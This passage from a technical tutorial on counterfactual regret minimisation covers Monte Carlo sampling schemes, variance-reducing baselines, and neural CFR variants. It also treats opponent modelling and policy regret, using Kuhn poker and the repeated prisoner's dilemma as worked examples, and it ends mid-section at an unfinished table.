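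$$x(z)=\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z[I])\,\pi^\sigma(z[I],z)\,u_i(z)$$

to the counterfactual value of $I$. The sampled value uses only the endings in the block, and divides each contribution by the probability of including it:

$$\tilde v_i(I,\sigma\mid j)=\sum_{z\in Q_j\cap Z_I}\frac{x(z)}{q(z)}$$

The proof that this estimate is right on average takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_j q_j\,\tilde v_i(I,\sigma\mid j)&=\sum_j\sum_{z\in Q_j\cap Z_I}\frac{q_j}{q(z)}\,x(z)\\
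&=\sum_{z\in Z_I}\frac{x(z)}{q(z)}\sum_{j:\,z\in Q_j}q_j\\
&=\sum_{z\in Z_I}x(z)=v_i(I,\sigma)
\end{aligned}$$

The last step works because the inner sum is $q(z)$ by definition. Every ending needs a positive probability of being sampled, or the estimate would miss its contribution.

Regrets are differences between such values, so the sampled regrets are also unbiased, and the program adds them to its totals as before. Regret matching keeps regret low against any sequence of payoffs, including noisy ones. The sampling errors average zero given everything that happened earlier, so their sum typically grows only like $\sqrt T$ and becomes negligible after dividing by $T$.

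### Chance, external and outcome sampling

**Chance sampling** draws the cards and explores every action of both players. The probability of the deal appears in both $x(z)$ and $q(z)$ and cancels, so the program can leave it out. Zinkevich and colleagues used this scheme in their 2007 hold'em experiments. It saves a lot of work in poker, where the deals make up most of the tree, but none in a game without chance events.

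**External sampling** also samples the opponent's actions, and tries every action of the player it is updating. It then does the same for the other player. The factors for chance and the opponent cancel completely, which makes the code short:

```
walk(h, i):              # gives player i's sampled payoff from h
    if h is an ending:
        return player i's payoff
    if the next event at h is chance:
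        return walk(h + a sampled outcome, i)

    I = the information set containing h
    strategy = regret_matching(regret[I])
    if the opponent acts:
        strategy_sum[I] += strategy
        return walk(h + an action sampled from strategy, i)

    for each action a:
        value[a] = walk(h + a, i)
    mean = sum over a of strategy[a] * value[a]
    for each action a:
        regret[I][a] += value[a] - mean
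    return mean
```

This code uses no reach probabilities. It samples the opponent's actions from the opponent's strategy, so it visits each history roughly in proportion to the weight that the reach probability would have given it. It adds to a player's strategy sums on the passes that sample that player's actions, so those sums don't need the weights either. In games with hidden moves, one pass can reach the same opponent information set twice, and the version by Lanctot and colleagues then reuses the action it sampled the first time.

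**Outcome sampling** draws a single complete play and updates only the information sets along it. The program sees the result of just one action at each decision, so it has to estimate the others from that result. Let $a^*$ be the action in the sampled play. The weight at information set $I$ is

$$w=\frac{u_i(z)\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(z)\,\pi_i^\sigma(z[I]a^*,z)}{q(z)}$$

and the sampled regrets are

$$\tilde r(I,a^*)=w\,\big(1-\sigma(a^*\mid I)\big),\qquad \tilde r(I,b)=-w\,\sigma(a^*\mid I)\ \text{ for every other action } b$$

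The factor $\pi_i^\sigma(z[I]a^*,z)$ covers the player's own decisions after $a^*$. It is easy to include the probability of $a^*$ by mistake, which makes the weight too small whenever the player mixes.

### One outcome sample in the queen example

Suppose both players choose their actions uniformly at random, and the program samples actions with the same probabilities. It deals player 1 the queen and player 2 the jack. Player 1 checks, player 2 bets, and player 1 calls and wins 2 chips.

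This play had a probability of 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/48. The factors for chance and player 2 multiply to 1/12, and player 1 has no decisions left after calling, so the last factor is 1. The weight is therefore 2 × 1/12 × 48, or 8. Player 1 calls half the time, so the sampled regrets are +4 for calling and −4 for folding.

Three other plays reach the same decision, each also with probability 1/48:

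| Play | Weight | Regret for calling | Regret for folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call against the jack | 8 | +4 | −4 |
| Call against the king | −8 | −4 | +4 |
| Fold against the jack | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| Fold against the king | −4 | +2 | −2 |

Eleven hands in twelve never reach the decision and add nothing to its regrets. Over all plays, the average regret for calling is (4 − 4 + 2 + 2)/48, or +1/12, the same as in the full pass. But the standard deviation of a single sample is about 0.91, eleven times the average regret.

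The other schemes are less noisy because they cover more of the tree. The last column gives the number of samples needed, if the strategies stay fixed, for the typical error of their average to fall to 1/12, which is the size of the regret.

| Scheme | Endings visited per pass | Standard deviation | Samples until the error equals the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass | 30 | 0 | |
| Chance sampling | 5 | 0.31 | 14 |
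| External sampling | 2 or 3 | 0.45 | 29 |
| Outcome sampling | 1 | 0.91 | 119 |

Sampling doesn't save work in a game this small. Fourteen chance samples visit 70 endings and still leave a large error, while a full pass visits 30 and leaves none. Sampling helps when a full pass takes so long that sampled updates could improve the strategy thousands of times before it finished.

### The sampling strategy and the learned strategy

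In outcome sampling, the program can pick plays using a different strategy from the one CFR is learning. The sampling strategy affects only how often the program looks at each play, and dividing by $q(z)$ corrects for that, so the program still estimates values under the learned strategy.

The method would fail if the program sampled actions using only the strategy it is learning. In the second iteration of Kuhn poker, player 1 bets every queen, so the program would never sample a check with the queen and never learn whether to call a bet after checking. Lanctot and colleagues therefore chose a uniformly random action with probability 0.6 at each decision, and otherwise followed the current strategy. Player 1 then checks in 30% of the samples in which it holds the queen, even when the current strategy always bets.

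Sampling the opponent's actions from their actual strategy is convenient because the strategy's probabilities then cancel from the weight. This is also why outcome sampling can work against a real opponent whose strategy the program doesn't know.

### Regret bounds

Full CFR keeps a player's average regret below $\Delta M_i\sqrt m/\sqrt T$. Lanctot and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-p$, external sampling satisfies the same bound multiplied by $1+\sqrt{2/p}$. For 99% confidence the factor is about 15, so guaranteeing the same regret takes about 230 times as many iterations. The factor doesn't grow with the game, so larger games benefit more from the work saved in each iteration. If both players make about the same number of decisions, an external sample visits roughly the square root of the number of histories.

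Outcome sampling adds a further factor of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability of sampling any ending that chance and the opponent can reach. In Kuhn poker with uniform sampling, $\delta$ is 1/48, which multiplies the number of iterations by another 48², or about 2,300. This factor can be much larger in longer games. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (El Jaafari, 2025) gives the smallest probability as $(\varepsilon/m)^d$ for a game with $d$ decisions and $m$ actions at each, where the sampler picks an action uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$. With two actions, 20 decisions and $\varepsilon=0.6$, that is about 3.5 × 10^−11.

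*Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (2020) improved both results. The dependence on confidence falls from $\sqrt{1/p}$ to $\sqrt{\log(1/p)}$, so going from 99% confidence to 99.9999% multiplies that term by about 1.7 instead of 100. For outcome sampling, the paper also introduced a balanced sampling strategy, which gives every sequence of the player's own actions a reasonable probability. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 1 could check two thirds of the time and then call or fold equally often, so that the sequences bet, check-call and check-fold each have probability 1/3. With balanced sampling, the bound grows with the number of action sequences in the game instead of with one over the smallest probability.

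The same analysis allows other regret minimisers to replace regret matching. With external sampling, the family of methods that includes Hedge did better than regret matching in four of five games. In most cases, though, only the best of the four step sizes tried did better, so regret matching remains easier to use.

### The 2009 experiments

Lanctot and colleagues timed one iteration of each method on four games. Three of these were one-card poker, which is Kuhn poker with 500 cards; latent tic-tac-toe, which reveals each move one turn late; and Princess and Monster, a chase in which neither player sees the other.

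| Game | Histories (millions) | Full pass | External sample | Outcome sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker | 22.4 | 28 s | 99 µs | 46 µs |
| Goofspiel | 98.3 | 110 s | 150 ms | 150 µs |
| Latent tic-tac-toe | 70.4 | 38 s | 70 ms | 62 µs |
| Princess and Monster | 91.8 | 120 s | 28 ms | 85 µs |

In the time needed for one full pass through one-card poker, the program could draw about 280,000 external samples or 600,000 outcome samples. External sampling is so fast there because almost all the branching comes from the deal. In Goofspiel, the player being updated has many actions at each turn, so an external sample takes a thousand times longer than an outcome sample.

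To compare the methods fairly, the researchers measured exploitability against the number of histories visited. In Goofspiel, both sampled methods reduced exploitability below 0.5 after a few million histories, while full CFR needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat full CFR by a wide margin in every game except latent tic-tac-toe. Outcome sampling was the best method in Goofspiel but did worse than full CFR in latent tic-tac-toe.

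Full CFR was competitive only because it skipped parts of the tree that the opponent's strategy never reached. In latent tic-tac-toe, the first iteration visited 142 million histories and some later ones only 5 million. The bounds were also a poor guide to choosing a sampling strategy. They favour making the rarest play as likely as possible, but sampling likely plays more often helped in practice.

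Sampling made it possible to apply CFR to much larger games. Libratus and Pluribus, the programs that beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, both used variants of sampled CFR to compute their initial strategies, according to Farina and colleagues. Graphics processors have since made full passes much faster. In *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) report speedups of up to four orders of magnitude over OpenSpiel. The old timings are therefore no longer a reason to prefer sampling for games that fit in a graphics processor's memory.

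### Baselines

Much of the noise in outcome sampling comes from treating the actions it didn't sample as worth zero and inflating the value of the one it did. A baseline replaces the zero with a guess. If $b(h,a)$ is the guess for action $a$ at history $h$, and $q(h,a)$ is the probability of sampling that action, the estimate is

$$\hat u(h,a)=b(h,a)+\frac{\mathbf 1[a\text{ sampled}]}{q(h,a)}\big(\hat u(ha)-b(h,a)\big)$$

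where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the program sampled the action and 0 otherwise, and $\hat u(ha)$ is the estimate from the next history. The correction applies with probability $q(h,a)$ and the formula divides by the same number, so on average it adds exactly the error in the guess. A bad guess therefore adds noise but no bias.

In the queen example, a perfect baseline would assign calling a value of 2 against the jack and folding a value of −1. The sampled regret for calling is then always +3 when player 2 has the jack and −1 when player 2 has the king, whether the program samples a call or a fold. The standard deviation falls from 0.91 to 0.64, and the remaining noise comes from which hands reach the decision.

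Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018) introduced this method to CFR in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization (VR-MCCFR)*. They learned the baselines from past samples during the run and passed the corrected estimates up the tree, which also improved the estimates at every earlier decision. This reduced the variance by three orders of magnitude. On Leduc poker, the method needed 250 times fewer iterations than ordinary sampling to reach the same exploitability. Part of this gain came from CFR+, which had not helped sampled CFR before because the updates were too noisy.

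Those baselines stored one value for each information set and action. In the queen example, the baseline for calling would be 0, the average over the jack and the king, and the standard deviation would fall only to 0.86. But during self-play the program has access to both hands, so it can keep a separate baseline for each history. Davis, Schmid and Bowling (2019), in *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games*, found that this worked clearly better on Leduc poker. Even a fixed baseline, calculated as if both players would always check or call, did better than the learned values for information sets.

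They also proposed a predictive baseline. After updating the regrets along a play, the program already has its next strategy there, so it immediately estimates that strategy's value and uses the estimate as the next baseline. Under certain sampling schemes, this baseline is exact and the estimates along the sampled play have no variance.

A baseline matters most when typical payoffs are far from zero. Davis and colleagues showed this by making player 2 pay player 1 an extra 100 chips after every hand of Leduc poker. The payment doesn't affect any decision, but sampling without a baseline converged much more slowly. In the queen example, the same payment would raise the standard deviation from 0.91 to about 57, because the program would multiply the 100 chips by the weights too.

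Baselines reduce the noise in the estimated values. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, instead sampled the deals more evenly. Independent draws can produce the same deal several times in a row and miss another for a while. Their program starts with a random number between 0 and 1 for each chance event, adds about 0.618 at every visit, keeps only the fractional part, and uses the result to choose the outcome. Each outcome still has the right probability, but its observed frequency approaches that probability much faster.

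This change to one line of code lowered exploitability by 19% to 34% in Kuhn poker and several versions of Leduc poker, and by 4% in a small version of Goofspiel. It made no clear difference in liar's dice or larger poker games. The estimates can also become slightly biased, because past draws influence both the current strategy and the next draw.

### Neural networks in place of tables

Sampling reduces the work per iteration but not the size of the tables. In a very large game, the program will also never visit most information sets, so a table will have no data for them. A neural network can generalise to them from similar situations.

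*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) introduced the standard design, Deep CFR. In each iteration, Deep CFR takes a number of external samples and stores the sampled regrets in a large buffer. When the buffer is full, new entries replace old ones at random, so the buffer remains a fair sample of all iterations. Deep CFR then trains a network from scratch to predict the regrets in the buffer, and applies regret matching to the network's output. The network predicts average regret instead of total regret, which is enough because regret matching depends only on the ratios between actions. A second buffer stores the strategies, and a second network learns their average.

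Deep CFR did better than neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), then the leading neural method, in which each player learns a best response to the opponent's average past strategy. It was also competitive with tabular methods that used manually designed groupings of similar poker hands.

External sampling has to return to the same position and try each action, which requires a simulator. DREAM, published by Steinberger, Lerer and Brown in 2020, used outcome sampling and could learn from complete plays alone. It added a baseline, using a network to estimate the value of each history. But it still divided by sampling probabilities, so in long games a few enormous values could dominate the training data.

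McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, removed these weights. The weight in outcome sampling has two jobs. It makes up for some information sets coming up more often than others, and it turns the payoff of one play into an estimate of a history's value. ESCHER handles the first by sampling the updating player's actions from a strategy that never changes, usually a uniform one. Each information set's regrets are then all multiplied by the same constant, which cancels in regret matching. For the second, it uses the value network directly:

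$$\hat r(I,a)=q(h,a)-\sum_{a'}\sigma(a'\mid I)\,q(h,a')$$

Here $q(h,a)$ is the network's estimate of the value of action $a$ at history $h$, which includes the hidden cards. In the queen example with exact values, the sampled regret for calling is +3/2 against the jack and −1/2 against the king. Each history comes up once in 24 hands, so the average sampled regret per hand is 1/24. That is half the true regret, because the sampling strategy checks half the time.

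In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players don't see each other's moves, the measured variance was about 0.26 for ESCHER and 46 million for DREAM. Some of this difference comes from scale, since leaving out the weights shrinks the regrets as well as the noise. In the queen example, ESCHER with exact values has the same noise relative to the regret as outcome sampling with a perfect baseline. Having the regrets on a common scale still helps, because one network has to fit all the information sets at once.

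In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, ESCHER won over 90% of its games against DREAM and NFSP. Those two played no better than a random player, so the result is stronger evidence that they fail in long games than that ESCHER was close to equilibrium. ESCHER also depends on its value network, because nothing in its formula corrects a bad value estimate, whereas an unbiased method can correct a bad baseline.

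### Newer neural variants

Deep CFR, DREAM and ESCHER all approximate plain or linear CFR. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* extended the approach to the faster rules with truncation, discounting and prediction. These rules change the running total after every iteration, so a network can't learn the total by averaging one large buffer of old regrets. The new method trains each network on the previous network's output, discounted and truncated, plus the regrets from the latest iteration, so it can empty the regret buffer every iteration.

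The method also leaves out the opponent's reach probability, because this factor makes counterfactual regrets tiny at information sets that the opponent rarely allows play to reach, and networks have trouble fitting numbers of very different sizes. Without it, the network learns how much better an action is once play has reached the information set. A baseline like DREAM's reduces the noise.

The two versions converged faster than DREAM and a Deep CFR with outcome sampling on most of eight test games. All four programs then trained on flop hold'em, a shortened form of hold'em, and played five rule-based opponents with different styles. The new versions won 11.6 and 11.3 chips on average, while DREAM lost 2.0 and Deep CFR lost 7.8. This is good evidence that the new versions learned to play better poker, but results against five fixed opponents don't measure how exploitable a strategy is.

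El Jaafari studied the problems that arise when a network also selects which actions to sample. The network can assign so much probability to some actions that it stops sampling others, or samples them so rarely that their importance weights become extremely large. Mixing in some random actions prevents both problems. The best combination of this and other fixes reduced exploitability from 0.156 to 0.063 in Kuhn poker and from 0.370 to 0.239 in Leduc poker. In Kuhn poker, using all the fixes at once was worse than using none. Even the best Kuhn result is far worse than tabular CFR's, so networks are a poor choice for small games.

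### Do simpler policy-gradient methods do as well?

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's action probabilities directly, making actions more likely if they earned more than expected. They need no regret totals or average strategy. For years, researchers assumed these methods would fail in games with hidden information, because two such learners tend to cycle through strategies as each adapts to the other.

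*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem was mostly poor tuning. They started from magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method that had matched CFR in small games. It increases the expected payoff, keeps the strategy close to a reference such as uniform play, and limits the size of each change. PPO, a widely used general method, has similar components, but researchers usually run it with much less pressure to keep the strategy mixed.

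The study tested seven algorithms on liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, and software written for the study computes exact exploitability in under two minutes. The study tried 50 settings for each algorithm on each game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in total.

PPO and two other policy-gradient methods, magnetic mirror descent and PPG, had the lowest exploitability and were roughly level. NFSP and R-NaD occasionally matched them. R-NaD helped the program DeepNash reach the level of human experts at Stratego, as *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. ESCHER was "uniformly noncompetitive", even in phantom tic-tac-toe, where it had been about as good as DREAM and NFSP in the direct matches reported in its own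 paper. One likely reason is that ESCHER samples uniformly, so much of its training covers lines of play that sensible players would avoid.

This is strong evidence against ESCHER but much weaker evidence against neural CFR in general. ESCHER was the only CFR-based method in the comparison, four of the five games were similar, and every run stopped after 10 million steps, when exploitability was still falling. The paper on the newer discounted variants compared them with two older policy-gradient methods, which worked in Kuhn poker but did badly in harder games. It didn't test a well-tuned PPO, so neither study compares the best methods of both kinds.

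*FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, follows up on this result. It uses PPO with a fixed amount of pressure to mix and with an amount that shrinks during training, and the two performed about equally well.

For a new game too large for a table, PPO with strong pressure to mix actions is a sensible first attempt because it is simple and widely available. If the rules are known and the tables fit in memory, ordinary CFR is still hard to improve on. Rudolph and colleagues used tabular discounted CFR to compute the near-equilibrium strategies they tested the networks against.

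## What live play leaves unobserved

An equilibrium strategy needs no information about the opponent, but it gives up most of the profit available against a weak opponent. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) note that player 1's equilibrium strategies in Kuhn poker lose 1/18 of a chip per hand unless player 2 makes an obvious blunder, such as folding the king. To win in the long run, player 1 must depart from equilibrium and exploit player 2's subtler mistakes.

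Suppose player 2 never bluffs with the jack after a check, but otherwise follows the equilibrium strategy. Player 1 can then bet every king, check every jack and queen, and fold them to a bet. Player 1 then wins 1/18 per hand instead of losing 1/18.

To find improvements like this during play, CFR would have to update its regrets against the real opponent. This update needs values that live play doesn't show, and predicting the opponent's actions with a model is only one way to get them.

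### Why one hand is not enough

CFR's exact update needs a value for every action at every information set. Farina and Sandholm (2021) write in *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* that most algorithms of this kind must know the payoffs "even in parts of the decision space" that play did not reach.

Each value depends on both the opponent's earlier choices and their later replies. Take player 1's opening decision with the queen. If player 2 calls a bet with the jack with probability $q$ and folds the king with probability $f$, betting has a counterfactual value of

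$$\frac{q+3f-1}{6}$$

This is 1/6 against the uniform player 2 of the first iteration and −1/6 against a player 2 who makes neither mistake. If player 1 checks instead, player 2 never has to answer a bet, so the hand provides no evidence about $q$ or $f$.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, note that the record of a finished game with several decisions contains only the actions along one path. It doesn't show what the opponents would have done at information sets that a different strategy might have reached.

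Farina and Sandholm distinguish three kinds of feedback:

- **Full feedback** includes enough information to calculate the payoff of every strategy in that round. Plain CFR needs this.
- **Bandit feedback** is only the payoff that the player received.
- **Interactive bandit feedback** also includes what the player observed along the way, such as the opponent's bets. This is the closest to live poker.

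Hidden cards make an opponent's strategy even harder to estimate. If we never see the card behind a bet, we don't know which of the opponent's information sets to count the bet under. When all actions and positions are visible, a player can count how often the opponent chooses each action in each situation, and these frequencies approach the opponent's true strategy if that strategy stays fixed. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) calls this case straightforward, but finds that existing methods fail to model even fixed opponents accurately in small two-player games with hidden information.

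### The queen example with an unknown opponent

Player 1 has checked the queen and player 2 has bet. Let $b$ be the probability that player 2 bets the jack in this situation, and $k$ the probability that player 2 bets the king. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the two possible histories have weights $b/6$ and $k/6$. The counterfactual values are

$$\text{call}=\frac{2b-2k}{6},\qquad \text{fold}=-\frac{b+k}{6}$$

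Calling is better only if $b$ exceeds $k/3$. If the opponent always bets the king, calling is worthwhile only when they bluff with more than a third of their jacks. If they bet only half of their kings, the threshold falls to a sixth.

| Player 2's strategy | $b$ | $k$ | Call | Fold | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.17 | fold |
| Equilibrium | 1/3 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.22 | equal |
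| Bluffs rarely | 0.2 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.20 | fold |
| Ignores the card | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.20 | call |

If player 1 folds, player 2 takes the pot without showing a card. Player 1 knows that folding lost 1 chip, but not whether calling would have won 2 or lost 2. If player 1 calls, the showdown reveals player 2's card, and player 1 learns what both actions would have paid in that hand. This is still only one sample from player 2's strategy, so seeing a bluff rules out $b=0$ but no other value of $b$.

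The last two opponents in the table show how little a player learns from folded hands. Both bet 60% of the time after player 1 checks a queen, so a player who always folds to a bet sees bets equally often from each. The value of folding is also the same against both, since it depends only on $b+k$, even though the player should fold to one opponent and call the other.

Showdowns after two checks show which cards player 2 chose not to bet, so over many hands they would help to work out $b$ and $k$. This requires player 2's strategy to stay the same from hand to hand, and the resulting estimates are already a simple opponent model.

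### Do the missing values require a model?

A 2009 paper by Lanctot and colleagues is usually cited for the claim that regret-minimising programs need opponent models. They write that plain CFR "requires the opponent's policy to be known", which makes it unsuitable for learning during play. But they also describe outcome sampling, which avoids this requirement because it needs only the program's own probabilities and the result of the hand.

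In the queen example, we can see why this is possible. Calling is worth $(3b-k)/6$ more than folding. If player 1 currently calls with probability $c$, the regrets are

$$r(\text{call})=(1-c)\,\frac{3b-k}{6},\qquad r(\text{fold})=-c\,\frac{3b-k}{6}$$

The update therefore depends only on $3b-k$. An opponent with $b=1/3$ and $k=1$ produces the same regrets here as one with $b=1/5$ and $k=3/5$. Player 1 can estimate $3b-k$ by calling and recording the results, without estimating either probability, because each call gains 3 chips compared with folding if player 2 has the jack and loses 1 if player 2 has the king.

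A model is still useful because one observation can improve several decisions. Player 2 can't see whether player 1 has checked a queen or a king, so $b$ is the same in both cases. When player 1 checks the king, player 1 wins an extra chip from each bluff. A player with a model can therefore use the bluffs they saw while holding the queen to decide how to play the king. A player who only records the results of calling with the queen has to learn the value of checking the king separately. This hardly matters in Kuhn poker, but a hold'em player will never reach most information sets.

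So live updating needs some source for the missing values, and an opponent model is one possible source.

### Four sources of values

The table shows how each source would value a call with the queen.

| Source | Value of a call with the queen | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Known strategies | calculated from the true $b$ and $k$ | the opponent really uses the known strategy |
| Opponent model | calculated from estimates of $b$ and $k$ | the opponent will keep playing as the model predicts |
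| Reweighted observations | estimated from the results of actual calls | the player tries every action often enough |
| Strong opponent | calculated from the $b$ and $k$ of a good player, such as 1/3 and 1 | the opponent is strong, if the values are to be accurate |

A player who knows the opponent's strategy, as in self-play, can compute exact values. A live player rarely knows it, with exceptions such as when the opponent is a program with a published strategy.

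An opponent model replaces the unknown probabilities with estimates, and the calculation is then the same as in self-play. Making these estimates can require strong assumptions. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed and that the learner knows the rules and the probabilities of chance events. Its convergence guarantees also require the learner to explore sufficiently.

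However, the model doesn't have to be right everywhere. The paper calls two opponent strategies observationally equivalent if they would produce the same distribution of observations whatever the learner did. For example, if an opponent always folds a certain hand in the first betting round, changing only how they would play that hand later gives an equivalent strategy. Since the observations include the learner's payoff, each learner strategy earns the same against two equivalent opponents, so it doesn't matter which one the model contains. The two opponents who bet 60% of the time are not equivalent, because a player who called would get different results against them.

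**Reweighted observations** use the results of play directly, scaled up to compensate for actions the player rarely tries. *Online Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Repeated Imperfect Information Extensive Games* takes a related approach, estimating counterfactual values from observed results. It calls computing these values during play "the core problem". It avoids a model because the best response to a mistaken model may be a poor response to the real opponent. The estimates are noisy, since the player has to learn from a small number of results at each decision.

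**Assuming a strong opponent** means calculating how both sides should play the rest of the hand and using the resulting values, as re-solving does. In large games the calculation has to stop before the end of the hand, and *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) uses a trained neural network to estimate the counterfactual values at the stopping points. These values don't come from watching the actual opponent, so they can be ready before the first hand. They will be wrong for a weak opponent, and the player may fail to exploit that opponent's mistakes. In the queen example, $b=1/3$ and $k=1$ make calling and folding equally good, even if the real player 2 never bluffs.

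### When the opponent would have reacted

By filling in the missing values, we learn what the opponent's strategy in each round would have done against a different action, but not what strategy the opponent would have used if we had played differently in earlier rounds. External regret doesn't account for this either.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much difference this can make. In each round, two players independently choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying your previous move.

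If you cooperate for ten rounds, the opponent does too, and you earn 30. Constant defection would earn 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, because the opponent would start defecting in the second round. If you hold the opponent's moves fixed, you would wrongly estimate 5 a round, or 50 in total.

| Your play for ten rounds | You earn | Best single action, opponent's moves fixed | Best single action, opponent reacts |
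|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperate | 30 | defect, 50 | cooperate, 30 |
| always defect | 14 | defect, 14 | cooperate, 30 |

The cooperative player has an external regret of 20, while the defector has none and earns less than half as much. De Farias and Megiddo (2003), in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, used this example to argue that external regret makes sense only if the opponent's choices don't depend on the player's. Defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating against any fixed move, so a player who keeps external regret low must defect almost always. This is true even if the player knows the full payoff table and sees every move.

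### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to deal with this. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the player's payoff in round $t$ after choosing actions $a_1$ to $a_t$, including the effect of the opponent's reactions. Policy regret is

$$P^T=\max_a W(a)-\overline W,\qquad W(a)=u_1(a)+u_2(a,a)+\dots+u_T(a,\dots,a)$$

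Here $W(a)$ is what the player would have earned over $T$ rounds by choosing $a$ in every round, with the opponent reacting to those choices, and $\overline W$ is the expected total from the player's actual strategy. External regret replaces each term of $W(a)$ with $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)$, so the opponent still reacts to the original actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant cooperation has a policy regret of 0 and constant defection has one of 16.

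An algorithm can also keep its external regret low by making the alternatives look bad. It might find an action that provokes the opponent into making every action lose equally in the next round. If it keeps choosing that action, it loses heavily, but its regret stops growing because every alternative would have lost just as much.

Policy regret is a more sensible target, but no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. In the first round, any algorithm must choose some action $y$ with positive probability $p$. Suppose the opponent responds to $y$ by imposing a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does, but imposes no loss on a player who starts with any other action. The algorithm's expected loss then grows like $pT$, while a player who always chose another action would have lost nothing. External regret is still zero, because the player's choices no longer affect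 the loss after the first round. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses the same construction for games with several steps, where the player could do better only by going "back in time".

Real opponents are usually more forgiving. If an opponent reacts only to the last $m$ rounds, the player can repeat each action for a block of more than $m$ rounds and treat the block's average payoff as a single result. Against tit-for-tat, which reacts only to the previous round, ten rounds of cooperation earn a total of 27 if the player defected just before and 30 otherwise, while ten rounds of defection earn 10 and 14 in the same cases. An ordinary regret-minimising algorithm choosing between blocks would therefore learn to cooperate.

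Longer blocks waste a smaller share of rounds on the opponent's adjustment, but give the algorithm fewer results to learn from. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that, with a suitable block length, total policy regret for a player who sees only their own payoffs grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, compared with about $\sqrt T$ for external regret. Ignoring constants, average regret per round after a million rounds would be about 0.01 instead of 0.001. De Farias and Megiddo's earlier algorithm also plays each strategy for several rounds at a time, increasing the number with each use, and rates it only by what it earned. It can lead to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

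The definition above compares the player only with constant actions. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, extend the comparison to strategies that react to past play and change over time. If both players use tit-for-tat, the only profitable change is to defect in the final round, which gains 2 in total with the payoffs used here. External regret would grow by 2 in every round. Liu and colleagues also prove that their form of regret can't be kept low without limits on how much the players' strategies depend on the past.

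Policy regret and external regret can conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a player earns 1/2 for repeating the same action and 1 for switching after two identical actions. If the last two actions differed, the player earns nothing. Never switching is the best policy, but it has high external regret because switching in any given round would have earned 1/2 more in that round. Any player with low external regret must earn almost nothing.

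But such an opponent is contrived. The same paper proves that low external regret also gives low policy regret if both players use stable learning algorithms, whose strategies change only slightly when the last few moves change. Hedge is one example. Playing a few moves differently against an opponent who learns this slowly would have had little effect on what they did next.

In two-player zero-sum games, external regret is also useful against opponents who react. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Best of Both Worlds* for symmetric games, where both players have the same options. In these games, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even against any opponent. A player with low external regret does almost as well as that strategy would have against the same moves, so their total loss over $T$ rounds can grow no faster than about $\sqrt T$, however the opponent adapts.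 A reactive opponent can still make the player miss profits that external regret doesn't count.

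## Estimating an opponent's strategy from partly observed hands

An opponent model has to give a probability for every action at every one of the opponent's information sets, even though past hands reached only some of them and often ended with the opponent's cards still hidden. The usual way to build one is Bayesian:

1. Choose a prior, which weights the possible strategies by how plausible they are before the first hand.
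2. For each strategy, calculate the likelihood of each hand, meaning the probability of what the player saw. If the opponent's cards stayed hidden, add up the probabilities for all the cards they could have held.
3. Multiply the prior by the likelihoods of all the hands and rescale. The result is the posterior.
4. Take the average or the most probable strategy from the posterior, including its probabilities at information sets that no hand has reached.

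Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, worked this out for poker. Let $\beta(a_j\mid D,s_j)$ be the probability that an opponent holding cards $D$ takes action $a_j$ after the public events $s_j$. Then

$$L_{\text{showdown}}\propto\prod_j\beta(a_j\mid D,s_j),\qquad L_{\text{fold}}\propto\sum_{D'}\prod_j\beta(a_j\mid D',s_j)$$

The player's own action probabilities are the same whichever strategy the opponent uses, so they don't affect the estimate. The formulas assume a fair deck and an opponent whose strategy doesn't change from hand to hand.

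### Two opponents with the same betting rate

In the queen example, player 2 bets the jack with probability $b$ and the king with probability $k$. Suppose one opponent has $(b,k)=(0,1)$ and another has $(1/2,1/2)$. Both bet half the time after player 1 checks a queen, but player 1 should fold to the first and call the second. The table gives the likelihood of each observation, given player 1's response to a bet.

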